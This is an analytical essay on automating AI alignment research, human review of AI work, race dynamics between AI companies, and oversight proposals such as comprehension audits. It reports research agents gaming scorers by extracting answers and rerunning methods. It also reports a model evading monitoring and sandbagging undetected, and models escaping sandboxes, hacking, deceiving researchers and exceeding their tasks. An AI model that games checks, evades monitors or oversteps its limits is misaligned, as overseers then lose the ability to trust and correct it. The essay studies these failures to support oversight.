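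In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants at an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused the work. This is reassuring about the four models, but it doesn't rule out sabotage by a model that recognises the test.

### Research with and without clear scores

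Carlsmith also sorts research by how people judge it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment | Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a score improved | Making a model flatter its users less often | Easiest to evaluate |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning removes them or hides them | Fairly optimistic, because people have a good record of judging such work |
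| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Working out a strategy for making superintelligence safe | Most worried, because experts in such fields often go on disagreeing |

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did normal science badly, but the human graders saw what was wrong with both papers. This fits Carlsmith's view that people can judge this kind of work, at least when they know the subject as well as those graders did.

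Carlsmith expects capabilities research to be easier to automate than alignment research because more capabilities work has clear scores. He proposes automating empirical alignment research first and using it to find better ways of judging the rest. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps readers who had missed them. Such experiments work because the experimenters already know the answer. Carlsmith admits they are harder to run in conceptual fields, which have fewer agreed answers.

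He is somewhat reassured that companies also need to evaluate AI work in biology, business and AI capabilities, which gives them a financial reason to solve the problem. But the solution could come too late if companies automate capabilities research first and turn to other sciences only when their systems are much more powerful. A company can try again if a bad evaluation ruins a training run, but it may not get a second chance if one leads it to release a dangerous model.

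### What automated alignment researchers have done

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues, 2026) tested nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model teaches a stronger one but makes some mistakes. The agents had to find a training method to help the strong model do better than its teacher.

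The score is the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap, so it scores 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But the agents worked a combined 800 hours and could submit answers to the scoring server without limit, so they were partly practicing on the test set.

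The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On coding questions, they ignored the teacher and ran the code to see whether it was right. They extracted correct answers from the server by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the company detected and disqualified these entries.

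The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two areas the agents had not worked on while developing it. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The summary describes the method used in that test as the agents' most effective, but the technical report describes one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may not have been tested in production.

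The study supports Carlsmith in one important way. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken, so people could keep up with the research. They also chose a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, privacy violations and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip and was scored on three to five public benchmarks.

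The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In nearly every case, they reduced the bad behaviour in automated conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

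The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers, though each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it overstates their performance. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for dividing the work so that people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. They don't treat it as a direct comparison.

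In their experiment most relevant to a takeoff, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours to align a slightly stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result gives little evidence about whether a model could align a much stronger successor.

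Chen and colleagues also used automation to make the research easier to follow. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and a monitor rejected the method if the code did something different. The paper stayed fixed once results came in, so the agent couldn't change its explanation to suit them.

But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, as was the system that searched the agents' work for cheating afterwards. The search found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents re-running an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. The true number could be higher, because a trick that Opus 4.8 doesn't recognise as cheating could go unnoticed by both the agent and its monitor. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that more determined ones could tamper with the scoring.

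Chen and colleagues first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title describes the evidence better because it drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Agents can't optimise against a failure that nobody has learned to measure. Other failures might appear only when a model works for days, which would make each experiment much longer. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

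### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automated alignment research could fail even if no agent is scheming. In their scenario, agents and people produce evidence that the next model is safe. The evidence survives careful review and the company deploys the model, but the evidence turns out to be wrong.

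They focus on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which people judge wrongly in consistent ways. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people are good at it. An example of a task that is both fuzzy and hard to supervise is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one.

Such tasks are more common in alignment than in capabilities research. A company can easily test whether a model has become better at mathematics, but it cannot directly test whether a model would cause serious harm without giving it the chance to do so. Researchers therefore use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and judge how well each one predicts the behaviour they care about. Later experiments expose errors of judgement in most sciences, but a company might discover an error about alignment only after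 releasing a dangerous model.

Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons, besides the volume of agents' work, why agents' errors may be harder to find.

Training selects for errors that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which reviewers can spot 80. Training on the reviewers' feedback removes 75 of those 80 and none of the others. The agent now makes 25 mistakes, but reviewers can spot only five of them, so the share they can catch has fallen from 80% to 20%. Reviewers who rarely find anything wrong may conclude that the work is almost clean, even though 20 hidden mistakes remain. Training could also teach the agent to produce mistakes that look more convincing.

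Agents also make unfamiliar errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested can see the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

People may be unable to evaluate some arguments, for instance because they depend on new concepts or on patterns an AI system found in a vast amount of data. Machine-checked proofs avoid this problem in mathematics but rarely apply to alignment.

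Finally, agents' mistakes are likely to be correlated, because copies of one model share the same internal settings and learned from the same data.

These are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues cite, for example, tests in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, which shows that models sometimes give answers that look successful instead of honest ones. But the testers caught those claims, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. It is hard to measure how many errors go unnoticed.

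Carlsmith agrees that any safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do most of this conceptual work themselves while developing a trustworthy automated researcher, with agents running the experiments. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that experiments also require many judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an odd result. The two sides mainly disagree about how much judgement the agents' share of the work requires.

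### Ten studies with one flaw

Correlated mistakes matter most when people combine many studies into one verdict. Bowkis and colleagues imagine agents writing ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose the model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned before the studies. Each study gives a favourable result 90% of the time if the model is aligned and 30% of the time if it isn't. A favourable result is three times as likely from an aligned model, so it triples the odds that the model is aligned. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results raise those odds from even to about 59,000 to 1.

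Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong. If it is wrong, each study has a 90% chance of a favourable result whether or not the model is aligned. The table shows the chance that the model is misaligned if all the studies are favourable.

| Favourable studies | If they are independent | With a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
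| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |

Because the theory behind the studies may be wrong, ten favourable results improve the odds of alignment only tenfold, about as much as two independent studies would. A thousand more of the same kind would still leave the chance of misalignment at about 9%, because if the theory is wrong, they would all be favourable whether or not the system is aligned.

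One favourable study that doesn't depend on the theory would help much more, cutting the chance of misalignment from 9.1% to 3.2%. Testing the theory itself would help even more. If testing reduced the chance of a flaw in the theory from 10% to 1%, the original ten studies would leave a 1% chance of misalignment.

The example is easy because it gives the probability of a shared flaw. Real assessors may not know that their studies share an assumption, and if they treat the studies as independent, they will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues add that the connections between studies can change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't will fail at once.

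Ten studies by people who share a theory have the same problem. But people from different laboratories usually have more varied habits and training than copies of one model. Agents also make it easy to produce many such studies, which together look like stronger evidence than they are.

### Two remedies

Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways agents could learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks well. One is generalisation, in which developers train an agent on a related task that they can mark and hope the skill carries over. For example, they might want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Nobody can reliably mark such designs, so the developers train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

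This works only if the existing tests measure honesty. If they don't, the agent gets better at predicting the results of bad tests. To find out whether the skill carried over to designing experiments, the developers would have to mark the experiment designs, which they couldn't do. They need either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict whether the skill carries over, or a better way to mark the designs.

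The April study was partly an attempt to learn how to do this. Anthropic hopes that if agents find weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects, developers can use those methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzier tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, which suggests that it is still hard to predict how well a method will generalise, even between subjects with clear answers.

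The other remedy is scalable oversight, in which people and AI systems split the task into easier parts. Some parts still need judgement, such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about the next frontier model. Splitting the task still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

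The other problem is combining the answers. In a debate about a logical argument, the conclusion fails if any necessary step fails, so the judge may need to examine only one disputed step. A safety assessment depends on many probabilities that affect each other, and existing methods of scalable oversight have no good way to combine them, so the judge might assess all ten studies in the example correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

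Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. Developers could score the condensed version by how well a separate agent predicts the original conclusions from it. People would have less to read and fewer correlations to track. But the condensed studies could faithfully reproduce a mistaken assumption behind the original research.

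### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

AI checkers also depend on the evidence they can see, much of which comes from an agent's chain of thought. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating in the August study because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its chain of thought. Bowkis and colleagues likewise say that misalignment in today's models is often easy to catch, partly because the models write down their intentions.

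Chain of thought may be becoming a less reliable source of evidence about alignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card, a longer safety report, calls the decline in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast reports that the measure of how well the model controls its reasoning rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

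OpenAI's evidence comes mostly from tests in which it told Astra to hide its intentions, so it shows that Astra can do this, not that it chooses to. The company found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That comparison is hard to interpret because, if the monitor relied on chains of thought, a model that reveals less in them would get fewer flags even if it behaved just as badly. But Astra also did better on tests of whether it respects security boundaries, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

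Astra's design may have contributed to the decline. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports that part of the model passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times without writing them out as text. Studies have found that this technique can match ordinary designs with 50% to 90% less computing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to the design. Some outside experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

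Nobody has reported that AI agents chose this design, so Astra isn't an example of automation weakening alignment checks. But agents whose only goal was to reduce the computing that models use would have a reason to adopt such designs. A company can measure that saving immediately, but a loss of legibility is harder to measure. Companies can guard against this by measuring legibility too, as OpenAI did, and rejecting changes that reduce it too much.

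### When does AI checking weaken the coupling?

Automation weakens the link between faster takeoff and weaker alignment checking when it speeds up checks that people can trust. This works best for known failures with good tests, such as models agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. People write the tests, the agents can't see them, and a method that doesn't work gets a low score. The Anthropic studies suggest that agents can already speed up this work, which is probably the strongest evidence against the claim that automation must weaken checking.

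If agents write the assessment of a new model and other copies of the agents' own model approve it, people no longer have to judge the assessment themselves. But they do have to judge whether the reviewing copies are reliable, which can be just as hard.

Checking an AI checker can still be easier than checking the system it examines. A company can test one checker thoroughly with planted flaws and then use it many times, though the test covers only the kinds of flaws people thought to plant. The company can also use an older model that staff know well as the checker, but that model may be too weak to understand its successor's work.

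Adding checkers helps only if they miss different flaws. If one checker misses 30% of flaws, a second that makes independent mistakes would reduce the share that gets past both to 9%. If the second is a copy with the same blind spots, the share stays at 30%. With a model from another company, the share would probably be between 9% and 30%, because companies train on overlapping data with similar methods. A few human reviewers could remain useful even if each caught fewer flaws than the AI checker, because they may catch flaws it misses.

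How much AI checking helps also depends on the speed of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the work of checking a new model is judgement that agents can't yet do reliably. If agents did the other 60% instantly and the staff spent all their time on judgement, checking would go 2.5 times as fast. That would keep up with the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, but not with the tenfold acceleration of a software intelligence explosion. Better scalable oversight would reduce the share of work that needs human judgement. The share would rise if each generation of models needed more judgement than the last, which Bowkis and colleagues think is likely.

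## Will competition remove human sign-off?

It becomes more tempting to skip human review as agents get faster, even if reviewers work as before. Suppose a change to a training program takes eight hours to write, one to test, and one for a colleague to read and approve. Skipping the review would save a tenth of the time. If agents cut the writing and testing to half an hour in total, the change takes an hour and a half, and skipping the review would make the process three times as fast.

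Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that if its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude produces it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". The company expects its engineers to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and many of its staff think it already roughly is. Review would then be most of an engineer's remaining work.

A company can ease the bottleneck by hiring reviewers or giving them better tools. It can also have people read only the riskiest changes and let AI systems approve the rest, which is cheaper. How much it lets AI systems approve will depend partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

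### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

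Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The size of μ determines whether skill or risk-taking decides the race. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 10, teams usually differ in skill by several points, so recklessness rarely changes the winner. If μ is 0.5, a reckless team beats a fully careful one every time, no matter how skilled the careful team is.

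In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both start at a safety level of 0.9 and one lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.9 to the team and losing is worth nothing, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.009. The change also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team cuts its precautions, and its rival does the same for the same reason.

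The cutting stops when the gain and the cost are equal, at a safety level of 0.5. The winner then causes a disaster half the time. Both teams would have done better with full precautions, since each would still have won half the time and no win would have ended in disaster. For n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the general formula is:

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1.

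| μ | Neither team knows any capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The race gets safer as skill matters more, and generally gets more dangerous as more teams join. With five teams, a μ of 2 and no information, the chance of disaster is 60% instead of zero. Less enmity between teams also lowers the risk, and halving it in the worked case removes the risk.

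Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut back on safety. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 points ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a leader that is a full point ahead chooses complete safety. AI companies publish benchmark scores for each new model, so their situation is closest to the last column.

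Automating research probably lowers μ, because differences in skill matter less when a company can gain a lot of speed by dropping precautions. In the training program example, dropping review saved a tenth of the time before automation and two-thirds after it. Automation could also raise μ if better research agents let the leading company pull far ahead.

The percentages are not forecasts, and the model leaves out important factors. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in this model hurts all the teams equally. If an accident mainly hurts the company that caused it, through lawsuits or lost customers, that company has a selfish reason to be careful. The model also has only one race with one outcome, so nobody can learn from a small accident along the way.

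*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of even a very large catastrophe need not make competing teams slow down. If a team expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, it faces the same risk whatever it does, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. This reasoning is weaker if a team's own restraint makes its rival slow down too, or if its own system is more dangerous than its rival's.

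### Decisions that fit the pressure

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous models. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the case in the race model where everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. The policy governs whether to continue development at all, so the change isn't evidence that Anthropic has relaxed its review of individual pieces of work.

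Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, gave more direct evidence about review in his July guide, *Steps of AI Adoption*. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it places Anthropic "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". At step 3, AI systems review the code, and people look at the work only when something seems wrong. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands of them run at once. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither step includes a check that anybody understands the result.

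Cherny has a commercial reason to make full adoption of his product look normal, and his description may fit software teams better than the staff who train new models. Still, he presents less human review as progress, which would give companies that use the guide a reason to reduce their own review.

Companies also sometimes run their unreleased models without the safeguards they give the public versions. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that OpenAI deliberately left its safeguards off for the July test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models were also running without their usual monitoring when they hacked three companies during tests. Alan Chan, the lead author of the September paper, told reporters that missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, though he didn't name one. Competition is not the only explanation,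 because a company that wants to know how well a model can hack has to switch off the filters that make it refuse. It could still leave the monitoring on.

Spending on automated research also adds to the pressure to remove human sign-off, because the more a company spends, the more it loses whenever results wait for a person to read them. Piper cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally rose 100-fold in six months.

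### Decisions that go against it

OpenAI stopped work twice in 2026 while its rivals continued, so competition does not always prevent a company from pausing. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra the following week.

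The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network limits, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and restarted training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

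Anthropic slowed some of its work too. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI also gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, which draws on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

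The replacement arrived on 17 November, about seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The delay therefore hurt OpenAI but didn't stop it from competing. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model is OpenAI's first public system with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI development, and that the company widened its monitoring as a result. Such a model could also increase the amount of research waiting for review.

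Each of these decisions was a response to a visible problem, such as an escape or a failed test. In each case the company fixed containment or the model's behaviour, which it could do without asking people to read more of the agents' work. OpenAI even used agents to look for the weaknesses. The pauses are good evidence that a company will give up weeks of progress when danger is obvious and the harm falls mainly on itself. They are much weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a gradual loss of understanding, which gives no clear warning.

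The promise to admit outside evaluators comes closer to protecting human review. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and that Anthropic wants governments to require such access. Outsiders have since published findings from inside both companies, including METR's November study of the pace of progress at Anthropic.

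In October, METR and Redwood Research described a pilot review they had done at OpenAI earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Neither company has promised to let evaluators test whether its staff understand their own work.

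Anthropic argued in June that a unilateral pause would change who is in front without giving the world the discussion it needs. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

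### Testing whether people understand

Most proposals to pause AI development rely on evidence about the AI system, such as a dangerous test score. Bodkin and colleagues instead propose a rule based on how well staff understand their own research. In their comprehension audits, staff would explain their work to independent auditors, much as a doctoral student does in an oral examination.

The audit covers a "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, however many agents worked on it. The auditors spend perhaps 90 minutes questioning the people who directed the work and accepted the result. They may use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce their answers. They get too little notice to learn the subject beforehand, and the auditors look for evidence that they understood the work when they approved it.

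Each important aspect needs at least one person who can answer questions about it, but nobody has to understand everything. Together, the group's members must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions, and they must know the results well and have examined them carefully. They don't have to explain why the neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

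A team fails if it lacks significant understanding of something important, or if its understanding of an important component is generally poor. The company must then stop releasing anything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release systems and the company must withdraw the affected ones. Individuals face no punishment, because fear would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

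Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen audits would be enough to find at least one failure.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that 17 independent audits would all miss the problem is 0.75 to the 17th power, or a little under 1%. A company could therefore detect ignorance this widespread with 17 audits a quarter. But 17 passes in a row would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 16% of contributions would fail. To detect lower failure rates, auditors would need more audits or some way to pick out suspicious work.

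A pilot with 22 audits would take only about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the work of setting up access. Most of the effort would go into the learning that staff would have to do to pass, which is also the purpose of the proposal.

Because of that cost, competition could undermine the audits. Companies might ask for easier questions or narrower definitions of what is important. Auditors who rely on a company for fees or access might agree, and they can't easily find other clients because there are only a few frontier developers. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that governments require the audits and stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Their proposed pilot would be voluntary and would not restrict development, so it could test whether two auditors give the same grade but not whether a company would accept a failure that restricted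 its development.

A person can understand an experiment and still be wrong about it. Bodkin and colleagues say explicitly that errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures of comprehension, so a team that could explain every step of a badly designed test for deception would pass the audit. The audit checks that somebody could notice a mistake, and the company still needs other ways to find out whether anyone does.

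Supporters of AI checking object that if AI reviewers catch more flaws than people, requiring people to understand everything could slow research without making it safer. Bodkin and colleagues reply that human oversight should stay until somebody produces a strong safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. This puts the burden of proof on the companies that want to remove human oversight. But the same researchers who struggle to judge AI-written research would have to judge the safety case.

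### Reporting to outsiders

In their September paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI systems do, how fast those systems improve, and how people oversee them. The reports would also cover incidents with internal systems and how the company decides to use a new model more widely in-house. Independent inspectors could work inside some companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. IFP also proposes protecting whistleblowers and giving at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that would advise officials and companies.

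Reporting would fill many gaps in the published figures, but it doesn't ensure that anyone keeps reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of such a measure would indicate too much risk, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a threshold at which its own figures would trigger a limit. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one respondent said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract risk that motivated it. For example, compliance with a limit on the share of AI-written code would be easy to measure but would be weak evidence that people understand the research.

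The race model suggests that reports revealing how close a rival is could make the leader cut its precautions. Companies would avoid much of this problem by reporting to a regulator in confidence, or by publishing their safety practices but not their capabilities. If a company can see that its rivals have kept their reviewers, it has less reason to fire its own.

### Limits on using new models for research

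Other proposals would slow the research loop itself. Bodkin and colleagues describe a plan, published in August by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, that would cap the computing power companies use for capabilities research and require a delay before they use a new model for AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period, or requiring outside tests before companies deploy a model internally.

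A delay would give staff time to find flaws in a model before the model helps build its successor. If a company finished a new model every two months and had to wait three months before using it for research, its research agents would always be at least one generation behind its best model. Like a pause, a delay does little about lost understanding, because an older model can also write code that nobody reads.

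Caps would be hard to define. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its usefulness, so a company could label a lot of capabilities research as safety work. IFP proposes thresholds for specific research activities likely to pose severe risks. When a company passes one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and chips to safety research or to new uses of existing models. IFP says progress could still be much faster than today under such a policy. But it also says the automation of AI research and its risks are understudied, which makes it hard to know where to set the thresholds.

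Slowing research delays medical advances and other benefits, even if the policy works. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse the power to restrict research, for instance by slowing every company except one it favours.

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals in other countries might not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing has severe problems even for a country that cares only about its own interests. A country that accepted this would still want to know whether others were slowing down, and Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. IFP therefore wants the government and industry to build a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify.

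IFP would also tighten controls on chip exports to extend the American lead and gain time to manage the risks. In the race model, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. But if the controls also increase enmity, the leader would need an even longer lead to reach the same level of safety.

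## What happened when automation outran understanding in engineering and finance?

Other industries have automated work that their staff used to do and understand, and some then lost control of it. The table compares five cases on the same three questions.

| Case | Did automation raise speed or output? | Did the responsible people understand less? | What restored control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities before 2008 | Yes, banks could price and sell far more of them | Partly, because the experts knew the weaknesses | Market collapse, rescues and new rules |
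| Air France flight 447, 2009 | Not in this case | Yes, the crew did not recognise a stall | Nothing during the flight, then more pilot training |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Yes, one huge sale took 20 minutes instead of hours | Yes, traders could not tell whether prices were real | A five-second trading halt |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Yes, millions of orders in 45 minutes | Yes, staff could not find the cause | Knight stopped the orders, then regulators required better controls |
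| Chip design | Yes, engineers design much larger chips | Partly, because problems arise between teams | Far more checking, with worse results recently |

Four of these cases are famous because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often automation leads to failure.

### A formula for mortgage defaults

Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them in slices. The bottom slice took the first losses, and the top slice lost money only if a large share of borrowers stopped paying. The top slice's value therefore depended on how likely borrowers were to default together. In 2000, David X. Li published a formula, the Gaussian copula, that let banks summarise that likelihood with a correlation estimated from market prices, without studying the borrowers.

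A simplified example shows why the correlation matters so much. Suppose a security contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top slice loses money if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the top slice has about a one in 50 million chance of losing money. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a national housing slump, and each mortgage has a 25% chance of default in a slump and a 2.8% chance otherwise. The average chance of default is still about 5%, but the top slice has about an 8.5% chance of losing money.

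The formula could represent correlated defaults, but people used inputs that were too low. Meanwhile, output grew rapidly. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that in 2006 the rating agency Moody's gave 30 mortgage securities its top rating every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83% of them.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed people who built such models at banks and found that many knew the formula was inadequate. They kept using it partly because everyone else did, which made it a convenient way to communicate prices. So an organisation can employ people who understand a problem and still fail to act on what they know.

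### Banks' rules for models

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, replacing their April 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models. The new guidance recommends "effective challenge", in which objective experts analyse a model critically and get it changed if necessary. These experts need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to force a change. The modellers MacKenzie and Spears interviewed had the expertise but apparently lacked the standing to force changes.

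Under the guidance, banks should also consider whether several models depend on the same assumptions or data, the kind of weakness that made mortgage securities fail together.

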